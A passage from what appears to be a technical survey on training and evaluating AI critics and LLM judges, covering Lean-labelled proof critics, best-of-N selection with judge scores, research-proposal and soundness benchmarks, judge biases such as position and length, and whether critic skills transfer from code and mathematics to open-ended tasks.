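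A critic could help check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. But that is an informal task, so the critic could make the same kinds of errors as it does with proofs in ordinary language.

### Using Lean to train critics

Most mathematicians still write in ordinary language, and translating a proof into Lean can take an expert a lot of work. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean only to label training data. They asked Claude models to write each step of a proof twice, once in words and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code worked. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers used a second model call to try to exclude failures caused by faulty Lean code rather than faulty mathematics. This produced 152,005 labeled steps in 10,634 proofs, with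 no human labeling.

They then trained critics with GRPO to label the steps in words, without seeing any Lean. On a proof with an error, the reward was

$$R = 0.7\, R_c R_i + 0.3\, V$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and $V$ is 1 if its overall verdict is right. Because the two shares are multiplied, a critic that calls every step correct gets nothing for its step labels.

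Many of the labels are wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled as each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 in each class to be sound. Many of these were probably correct steps with faulty Lean code, so the critic may learn to reject some valid reasoning.

Even so, training raised a 4-billion-parameter critic's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) from 53.8% to 66.4% on IMO-GradingBench, a set of about 1,000 olympiad proofs graded by experts. Training on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for short solutions, raised it only to 57.0%. Training the same model to solve problems didn't help it judge proofs, although its own accuracy on final answers rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Much larger models still judged proofs better without special training, and a prompted Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4%.

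Using the critics to select proofs helped only slightly. Given 16 proofs per problem, the Lean-trained critic picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick. The critic trained on human labels reached 33.2%. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its acceptance was little help in choosing among them.

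## How reliable critics are in open-ended language tasks

Essays, advice and research proposals have no test suite or known answer against which to check a critic's judgments. Those judgments are usually compared with people's preferences, which differ. The readers who compared summaries for Saunders and colleagues agreed about 75% of the time, so a critic that matched one reader's choices on 75% of such pairs would do as well as another reader. The same score would be mediocre on code. A critic's accuracy on an informal task is therefore hard to interpret without the human agreement rate on the same pairs.

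Human agreement isn't the highest possible score, though. Suppose each of two readers independently picks the better text with probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two readers agree 75% of the time, the chance $q$ that each picks the better text is about 85%, so a critic that always picked the better text would match one reader's labels about 85% of the time. If they agree only 53% of the time, $q$ is about 62%, and that critic would match only about 62% of the labels. This calculation assumes that one text is better. When readers want different things, their agreement reflects how similar their tastes are.

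Most of the evidence below comes from prompted judges.

### Good scores overall, poor choices within a request

A judge's scores can track quality across a whole dataset and still be of little use for choosing among answers to one request. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) showed this with 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A prompted GPT-5 scored four answers to each request, all from Llama models, from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21.0% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

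The reference scores may have come from a stronger model, and are probably not human votes. They appear to be from the data used in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where a reference label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score. Human labels would normally cost far more than that.

An invented example shows how the two results fit together. A judge scores two answers to an easy request and two to a hard one:

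| Request | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer for both requests. The correlation is high because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy request above answers to the hard one. That doesn't help the system, which only chooses between answers to the same request.

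The real data had the same structure in a milder form. Differences between requests accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between requests, $r_b$, and the correlation within them, $r_w$. Landesberg measured $r_w$ as 0.27, which implies that $r_b$ was about 0.53:

$$r = r_b\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_w\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.41 + 0.06$$

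Only 0.06 of the 0.47 came from telling apart answers to the same request.

Easy comparisons can make a critic look better at choosing than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each request, the correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the other four answers. A small pilot made the comparison harder by drawing all four answers from one generator, as best-of-N systems usually do. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, but its choices achieved just 2.2% of the possible gain, a very rough figure because the pilot had only 24 requests.

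#### Tied scores

GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of pairs tied, and the system had to break ties at random. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores did not show.

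This did not hold in a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair among four answers. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain by comparing pairs and 26.2% by scoring answers separately. On 40 requests, GPT-5 achieved 68.6% by comparing pairs and 79.8% by scoring separately. The 79.8% is almost four times the 21.0% that GPT-5 achieved in the main study, and the small sample is unlikely to explain all of the difference, so the share of the possible gain that GPT-5 achieves varies between tests.

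Scoring each answer five times and averaging also breaks ties. In a trial on 500 requests, it cut the share of requests with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when the lead was small, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per request instead of 20. Asking the judge to think step by step before scoring did not help in a test on 300 requests, where accuracy fell from 39% to 35%, a difference that could be noise.

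A judge's estimates of its own uncertainty may also help identify which requests need a better judge. Landesberg asked the judge for a range around each score and sent the quarter of requests with the widest ranges to a better judge. This captured 26% of the benefit of sending the requests where the better judge would help most. Choosing requests by the gap between the top two scores captured 5%. The 95% ranges were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative.

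#### Differences between judges

Five other prompted judges scored answers to a shared sample of about 500 requests:

| Prompted judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a request | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

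Every judge did worse within a request than overall, but the best one still achieved over two thirds of the possible gain. If a model supplied the reference scores, some of GPT-5.2's lead may come from having similar preferences to that model. Landesberg estimates that achieving half of the possible gain requires a correlation within requests of about 0.42, and three quarters requires about 0.76. Anyone who plans to use a judge for selection should therefore measure this correlation on candidates as similar to each other as those the system will choose from.

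### Choosing between research proposals

Judging research proposals requires predicting which experiments are worth running. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether prompted models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was what research would help when defenses against malicious instructions do well on a benchmark but fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

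Before the discussions, the researchers barely agreed, with one researcher's preference between two proposals matching another's 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not talked to each other. Discussion alone did not raise this agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion matched other researchers' preferences 68% of the time, in 65 comparisons. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

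The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, so these are unusually clear cases. A system choosing among sixteen competent proposals would have to compare many that are closer in quality. Estimated human agreement is 77% on all 92 pairs and 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

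#### How much 92 pairs can show

The best of the models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The worst managed about 41%. With so few pairs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The human estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, because only 85 pairs could be checked against other researchers' scores. With both margins included, the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is 17 points, give or take 13, so it is probably real but could be small or very large. The true uncertainty is greater, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times.

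Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, so its score is weak evidence that it has any skill at this task. If every model's preferences were unrelated to the researchers', scores would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of 19 independent models would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning is slightly more convincing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both setups.

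Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the researchers at a rate near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe both as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error is too wide to rank these models reliably against Fable 5, but greater general ability did not visibly improve agreement.

#### Pairs that answer the same question

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Only these 18 pairs resemble best-of-N selection, where every candidate answers the same request.

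Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often ignored this instruction. On pairs that addressed the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Without the question in the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

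This is partly a difference in standards. The benchmark measures how well a judge predicts these ten people's judgments, and a judge that rewards proposals for addressing the requested problem does poorly. It is not necessarily a bad judge of research, though, because someone who asks for research on a particular problem may well want a proposal that addresses it.

A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to consider the proposals carefully. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The reader also pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently could not search the web. Both scores might rise with more effort, but it is not known which would rise faster.

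Showing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A critic trained on the preferences of a few people could learn the same shortcut, which would raise its score on a test set labeled by those people.

### Recognizing plans that can't work

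Rejecting an unsound experiment should be easier than choosing between two sound ones. An experiment that leaks test data into training, for example, is flawed whatever anyone thinks of the idea. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve prompted models on 1,099 plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results. A plan counted as sound or unsound according to the reviewers' scores for soundness. The benchmark omits the hardest cases, which are papers with middling scores or whose reviewers disagreed.

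With ordinary instructions, the judges accepted 91.8% of sound plans on average, but also 74.0% of unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the results for four of the models, along with $t/f$, the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is sound:

| Prompted judge | Instructions | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | $t/f$ |
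|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary | 96.1% | 74.0% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Strict | 35.9% | 10.9% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Strict | 76.1% | 60.7% | 1.3 |

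Ho and colleagues emphasize that strict instructions replaced one kind of error with another, since the judges then recognized only 36.2% of sound plans on average. This is a serious problem when judging a single plan, but it matters less for best-of-N selection, because other sound plans may remain. If 20% of the candidates were sound, a plan accepted by Gemini 3.1 Pro would be sound about 25% of the time under ordinary instructions and 45% under strict ones. Strictness has to be tuned separately for each model, because the instructions that made Gemini 3.1 Pro more useful led GPT-5.4 to reject everything.

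The labels are imperfect because the reviewers read complete papers. A reasonable plan may have received a low score because its results were unconvincing, which a model that reads only the plan can't know. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve machine learning researchers to assess 327 of the plans without seeing results. The models did a little better on these labels but still accepted 64.8% of the plans that the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher assessed each plan, so there is no rate of agreement between researchers to compare this with. If researchers often disagree about soundness, as they did about quality in *TASTE*, some of the models' apparent optimism comes from noise in the labels. But noise alone would make the models err in both directions, so it would not explain why they accepted nearly all the sound plans and most of the unsound ones.

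The optimism persisted both when judges had access to related literature and when Ho and colleagues used papers that the models were less likely to have seen in training.

### Outcomes instead of opinions

Experts can be wrong about research, so a model that disagrees with them may be right. A better test would compare judgments with the results of the experiments.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes close to this, although it tests doing research rather than judging proposals. A model designs experiments for an open-ended machine learning problem, a coding agent carries them out, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. Every model has the same coding agent, so differences in score should mostly reflect the choice of experiments. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight problems and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. To reach the same score, the human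 baseline needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude's runs cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

This result is compatible with poor scores on *TASTE*. A bad first choice wastes a few hours of computation for someone who runs experiments and learns from the results, whereas a judge that picks one proposal from a pile gets no feedback before the choice is final. The two benchmarks also tested different models. Still, *TasteVal* is good evidence that a model can fail to predict experts' preferences without being poor at judging which experiments are informative.

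#### Whether publication records measure quality

Publication and citation records are another possible source of ground truth. They are plentiful, require no paid raters, and reflect the decisions of thousands of researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, and measured how closely the proposals matched what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the ideas they proposed and the literature they cited.

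A proposal that matches later papers anticipated what the field would do. That is some evidence of quality, since researchers try to work on promising problems. But fashionable topics attract many papers whether or not they prove fruitful, and an excellent idea that nobody pursued scores no better than a bad one. Citations have similar problems, because they also depend on the size of the field and the fame of the authors.

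More data won't average out these errors, because they are systematic. A critic rewarded for predicting citations would learn to favor popular topics. Comparing only papers from the same field and year would remove much of that effect, but not the effect of famous authors. Experimental results would be a better record where they exist. For example, if two methods have been run on the same benchmark, the label can indicate which scored higher. But published results are also biased, because they overrepresent experiments that worked.

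How such a critic should be judged depends on its purpose. A funder who wants to know which work will be influential can reasonably use citations as ground truth, but a laboratory that wants to know which experiment will give a reliable answer needs a different standard. A critic can predict citations well and still be bad at identifying experiments that will give reliable answers.

### Taste in stories

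The only later outcome that could settle a disagreement about creative writing is whether readers liked the result. The Reddit votes that Raychev and colleagues used for stories record this, and their large supervised judge agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a single reader agrees with the vote. A vote pools many readers' opinions, so an individual reader might well agree with it less often than the judge does.

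Raychev and colleagues showed with small critics that reinforcement learning can teach a critic a particular taste, but this probably works only if the training labels reflect that taste. The 70-billion-parameter J1 hardly improved at judging pairs labeled by human preference, and its training pairs contained little information about what people enjoy.

A critic that agrees with readers may still be unable to explain a story's faults to its writer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded critics only for their verdicts, the critics became worse at giving experts' reasons. Such a critic may be adequate for choosing among sixteen stories but give poor advice on revising one.

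### Biases that affect the choice

When experts agree only 77% of the time, a judge's irrelevant habits, such as being swayed by the order of the options, can easily decide the outcome. A real bug in one of two programs may outweigh the effect of order, but two reasonable proposals may not differ enough to do so.

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. Reversing the order of two proposals in *TASTE* changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues used the standard remedy, which is to average the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 57.5%, so A wins, but by a small margin that a slight change in the prompt might reverse. Averaging cancels the preference for a position but doesn't improve the model's ability to judge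 the proposals, and the models most sensitive to order tended to score worse even after averaging.

The effect of length is harder to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. Landesberg used the length of each answer to correct judges' scores. This raised their correlation with the reference scores by 38% on average, and the share of the possible gain by 2.6 points. But when the corrected scores ranked one answer above another, the ranking matched the reference 3.7 points less often than before. Length had broken many ties, which helps a little even when the reason for choosing an answer is poor.

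A judge may also favor text written by itself or by a related model. *TASTE* can't show this bias because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. The Chatbot Arena study can't either, because every answer came from a Llama model. The bias would matter most in a system that mixes candidates from several generators and uses one of those generators as the judge. With a single generator, it raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has little effect on which candidate is chosen.

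Adding a second judge helps only if its biases differ from the first's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On criteria graded along a scale, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The study also combined them, using a decision model's answer when its confidence was high and a language model's otherwise. With small, cheap language models, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the right answers. Larger models from the same companies repeated the same errors. Agreement between two judges on an informal task is therefore weak evidence that either is right, even when the judges are built differently.

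## Whether critics carry over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Labels for essays and research proposals are scarce and noisy, so developers would like to train a critic to find faults in code and mathematics, then use it on everything else.

### Two views of what a critic learns

One view is that finding faults is mostly a single skill. A critic that notices when a calendar program books two meetings at the same time should also notice when a travel plan schedules two activities at once. Many faults take the same form in any subject, such as contradictions, ignored conditions in the request, and missing steps in the reasoning. If training on code teaches a critic to check each claim instead of trusting a confident tone, that habit should also help it judge essays.

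*CritICL* (2026) gives this view some support. It prompts a model with critiques of mistakes that smaller models typically make, and does not train a critic. On mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 59.7% with critiques of mathematical mistakes and 58.4% with critiques from GPQA's science questions. The study suggests that wrong assumptions, missing constraints and skipped steps occur in both subjects, while errors such as misapplying a formula are specific to one.

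The other view is that training works only where answers can be checked, so the advantage stays there. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". A task is verifiable in this sense if:

1. everyone agrees which solutions are good
2. checking a solution takes seconds
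3. many solutions can be checked at once
4. the check closely tracks real quality
5. solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed

Wei mainly argues that these properties let a neural network take many training steps, each with a clear signal. A program that merges bookings has the first four if there is a good test suite for it. An essay arguably has none of them, and Wei points out that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, argued in a 2025 blog post that verifiability is now the best predictor of which tasks AI can learn to do well.

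Wei also points out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. This is weaker evidence because, as Wei acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular.

The law concerns the task that a model trains on. For a critic, that task is judging, which is checkable wherever reliable labels exist, even if the critic is judging a story. The law doesn't cover whether a skill learned on one task will carry over to another, so someone could accept it and still expect a critic trained on code to judge essays well.

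### CriticGPT outside code

The best-known evidence of transfer comes from CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of the tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

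The difference between 24% and 6% may have arisen because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, or because its critiques changed how people rated them. The critiques may have revealed faults people would have missed, or persuaded them that minor faults were serious. Having people rate the same flagged answers without the critiques would have separated these two effects.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from training on code. CriticGPT started from a GPT-4 model that could already criticize many kinds of answers, and McAleese and colleagues do not report how a version without the critic training did on the same data. The reward model used to train CriticGPT was itself trained on general ChatGPT data as well as critiques of code. The experiment is good evidence that a critic trained mainly on code remains useful on other tasks, but it does little to show that the code training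 made it better at them.

### Transfer between checkable tasks

Several critics trained by reinforcement learning have improved results on checkable tasks that were not in their training data. The table shows how often the generator succeeded with and without a critic.

| Critic | Trained on | Tested on | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCritic | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (code) | 51.0% | 54.1% |
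| RefCritic | Mathematics | GPQA (science) | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| Critique-RL | Mathematics | TheoremQA (mathematics, physics, engineering, finance) | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| Caddie | Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | Retail customer service | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Caddie | Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | Airline customer service | 74.4% | 78.1% |
| Caddie | Questions with supplied passages | DeepDive (search) | 48.8% | 44.5% |

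Part of the 3.1-point gain on LiveCodeBench in *RefCritic* (2025) comes from having any critic at all. Prompting the untrained model to act as the critic raised the score to 52.4%, and training added the other 1.7 points. On GPQA, the benefit was larger when the system took a majority vote over 16 answers with the critic's help. Accuracy was then 65.1% with the trained critic, 60.6% with the prompted one and 61.6% with no critic.

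Xi and colleagues obtained the Critique-RL result in the table by testing the critic with a generator that reasons at length. The critic's advice carried over much better than its verdicts, which were right 93% of the time on MATH-500 but only 51% on TheoremQA. Since about 78% of the original TheoremQA answers were wrong, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right more often. A critic like this could help a generator revise its answers but would be poor at choosing among them.

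The customer-service results are encouraging because those tasks involve conversation and changes to customers' records, neither of which was part of Caddie's training. But Polezhaev and colleagues used only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks, and on the retail tasks a prompted Kimi K3 helped this agent more than Caddie did. Transfer can also fail between similar tasks, as the last row of the table shows. The critic trained with supplied passages made the agent worse at another kind of search, while the one trained with Wikipedia search raised the agent's score by a point.

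*Critique-Coder* (2025) tested whether training a model to judge code improves its general reasoning. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.1 points higher than its base model at solving logic puzzles, and about four points higher than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on code. The test did not measure how well the model judged other models' solutions.

### From checkable tasks to people's preferences

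Very few experiments train a critic only on mathematics or code and then test it on open-ended preferences. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* comes closest, with a critic called TIR-Judge that can run code while it judges. One version was trained only on reasoning tasks, one only on chat, and one on a mixture. Both specialized versions transferred poorly, and the mixture worked best. The paper's explanation is that the narrow training sets had too few prompts that called for tools. That makes sense for the chat-only version, but less so for the reasoning-only version, which should have had many chances to use tools.

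Results on different benchmarks also suggest that skill at judging mathematics is fairly specific to mathematics. In the same study, the 32-billion-parameter critics from *Reward Reasoning Model* and RM-R1 correctly judged about 95% of pairs of MATH solutions. On IFBench, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows instructions better, they scored 60.8% and 60.4%. A prompted Qwen3-8B scored much lower on the MATH pairs, at 80.2%, but slightly higher on IFBench, at 61.3%. These critics have different base models, so the comparison is rough.

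TIR-Judge itself did better on IFBench, where its 8-billion-parameter version, trained without distillation, scored 68.9%. Programs could check most of the instructions in its training data, such as word limits, but they can't check many of those in IFBench. The gain may therefore reflect transfer from checkable to uncheckable instructions, though some of it probably comes from the checkable instructions that IFBench also contains.

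J1 shows a similar pattern within one critic. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that reinforcement learning produced on each kind of pair that Whitehouse and colleagues tested:

| Test pairs | Source of the right verdict | J1, 8B | J1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Known answers | +7.1 | +12.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge | Known answers | +9.3 | +6.9 |
| MBPP-Plus, code | Tests | +3.0 | +6.4 |
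| IFEval, instructions | Programs | +1.2 | +5.0 |
| GPQA, science | Known answers | +1.8 | +4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preferences | +3.9 | +0.4 |

The larger critic gained very little on human preferences, but it had little room to improve. Its base model already agreed with 65.9% of them, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 agreed with only 68.0%. Lack of practice with chat cannot explain the small gain, because most of the critic's training pairs were ordinary chat requests. The smaller J1 started at 56.4% and gained more on preferences than on code, so the results do not show that the benefit steadily shrinks as tasks become harder to check.

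Results conflict on whether verdict rewards alone can teach a critic to judge informal tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce a stronger judge's preferences. Reinforcement learning was enough only when the judges also learned from the stronger judge's written reasoning. Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite for stories, where GRPO worked far better than imitating a larger model's reasoning.

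Generators seem to transfer better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the reverse. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a program that checked the answers. When a verifier supplied the rewards, gains on open-ended tasks leveled off whichever prompts the model trained on. If critics behave the same way, developers should train them on both kinds of task.

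### Problems whose answers are hard to check

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a method called RLLM to train a critic on mathematics problems whose answers rule-based verifiers struggle to check. A small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote solutions, and a larger model labeled them correct or incorrect. The 32-billion-parameter critic learned through GRPO to match these labels without seeing a reference answer. Its verdicts then served as rewards for training the generator. The table shows the generator's average accuracy on five mathematics contests.

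| Source of the generator's rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained by RL on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained by RL on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained by RL on the generator's own solutions | 43.4% |

The two critics trained on another model's solutions became more accurate at judging that model's solutions, but were no better than the prompted judge as a source of rewards for this generator. If a critic's skill doesn't carry over from one model's mathematics to another's, it seems unlikely to carry over easily from mathematics to essays.

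The differences are small, however. The best critic beat the prompted judge by 1.5 points, and most of that came from a single contest. On the other four, the critic averaged 45.9% and the judge 45.7%.

The study also compares easy-to-check and hard-to-check problems as practice for the generator, not as training for the critic. With the same critic supplying the rewards, the generator reached 43.4% after practicing on hard-to-check problems and 41.2% after practicing on easy-to-check ones.

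For open-ended tasks, RLLM prompted Qwen3-1.7B to compare pairs of its own answers rather than training a critic. Training on those judgments raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 37.5% to 43.9%. Its creative writing score rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, slightly below the 15.8% achieved with a conventional reward model.

### Making an informal task easier to check

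Wei argues that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a test suite. People can do something similar for informal tasks in several ways.

#### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality down into specific questions, often answerable with yes or no. For a letter asking a landlord to fix the heating, the questions might be whether it describes the fault, says when it began and sets a deadline. If $b_k$ is 1 when the letter satisfies item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight, the score is

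$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a letter that lacks only the deadline scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Training with rubrics as rewards uses this score instead of an overall impression of quality.

Each item in the rubric is easier to check than the letter as a whole, though a language model usually still has to do the checking. The rubric can't measure anything its writer left out, such as whether the letter is persuasive, and it can't distinguish between two letters that satisfy every item.

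Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much rubrics help in judging mathematical proofs, where experts can say what a good solution must contain. A rubric raised the precision of a prompted judge only from 22.9% to 24.5%. A critic trained by reinforcement learning without rubrics improved from 54.0% to 59.7% when given one at test time. But a critic given rubrics both in training and at test time reached only 39.7%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on them instead of examining the proof. Giving prompted judges a rubric or a correct proof did not help them pick the best of several proofs, and one judge did worse.

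#### Reference answers

A critic given a reference answer can judge a response by comparing the two. This works well if all good answers say the same thing, as with a factual question. But a critic that judges essays by their resemblance to a reference will undervalue a good essay that takes a different approach.

In the RLLM experiments, giving a prompted Qwen3-32B a reference answer raised its judging accuracy by 16%, and reinforcement learning raised it further, to 92%. The generator did no better as a result, reaching 43.2% when its critic had reference answers and 43.4% when it didn't.

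A reference answer doesn't help if the verifier can't reliably compare other answers with it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested verifiers on 168 answers that are especially hard to compare by rule. General-verifier, a small model fine-tuned for this purpose, agreed with human labels on 83% of them, and a prompted GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 95%. Training with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B raised a 4-billion-parameter generator's average score from 13.3% to 31.8%, while training with rewards from general-verifier lowered it to 9.5%.

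#### Sources and tools

A critic that can look things up or run programs can verify some of the claims in an informal answer. It can count the words in an advertisement, recalculate a budget or look for a quotation in the cited article. It still has to judge the advertisement's quality itself.

Tools help a critic only if it can use them well. In the TIR-Judge experiments, letting a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash run code raised its accuracy on the correctness half of PPE from 74.8% to 78.0%, but lowered its score on RewardBench, which includes chat and safety, from 93.4% to 90.1%. Running code hardly changed the smaller Qwen3-8B's score on PPE and lowered its IFBench score from 61.3% to 52.5%. After reinforcement learning with tools, Qwen3-8B reached 75.7% on PPE and 68.9% on IFBench.

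That training also discouraged the critic from running code unnecessarily. On chat and safety questions, a correct verdict earned a reward of 1 if the critic hadn't run any code and 0.1 if it had. Even so, a version trained on the same data without tools was slightly better at judging chat and safety. TIR-Judge's best-of-N tests covered contest mathematics, code and checkable instructions, so they don't show whether tools improve selection on open-ended tasks.

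#### Multiple choice

Pairwise critics train on a kind of multiple-choice question in which the correct option is the one recorded as preferred. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, trained generators on such questions instead. They turned about 20,000 recorded preferences into two-option questions and rewarded the model for choosing the preferred option.

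Training the models to choose between responses also made them better at writing. Across seven benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored on average 3.29 points higher than one trained in the usual way with a reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.6 points higher. This is some of the best evidence that judging and producing open-ended text draw on a shared skill. But two of the seven benchmarks mainly test instructions that a program can check, so the average does not measure open-ended writing alone.

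Choosing between two finished answers doesn't teach a model how long its own answers should be or whether either option is good enough. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on multiple-choice questions, the models' answers became much shorter. They fixed this by adding a small amount of training with a conventional reward model, so the method still depends on one.

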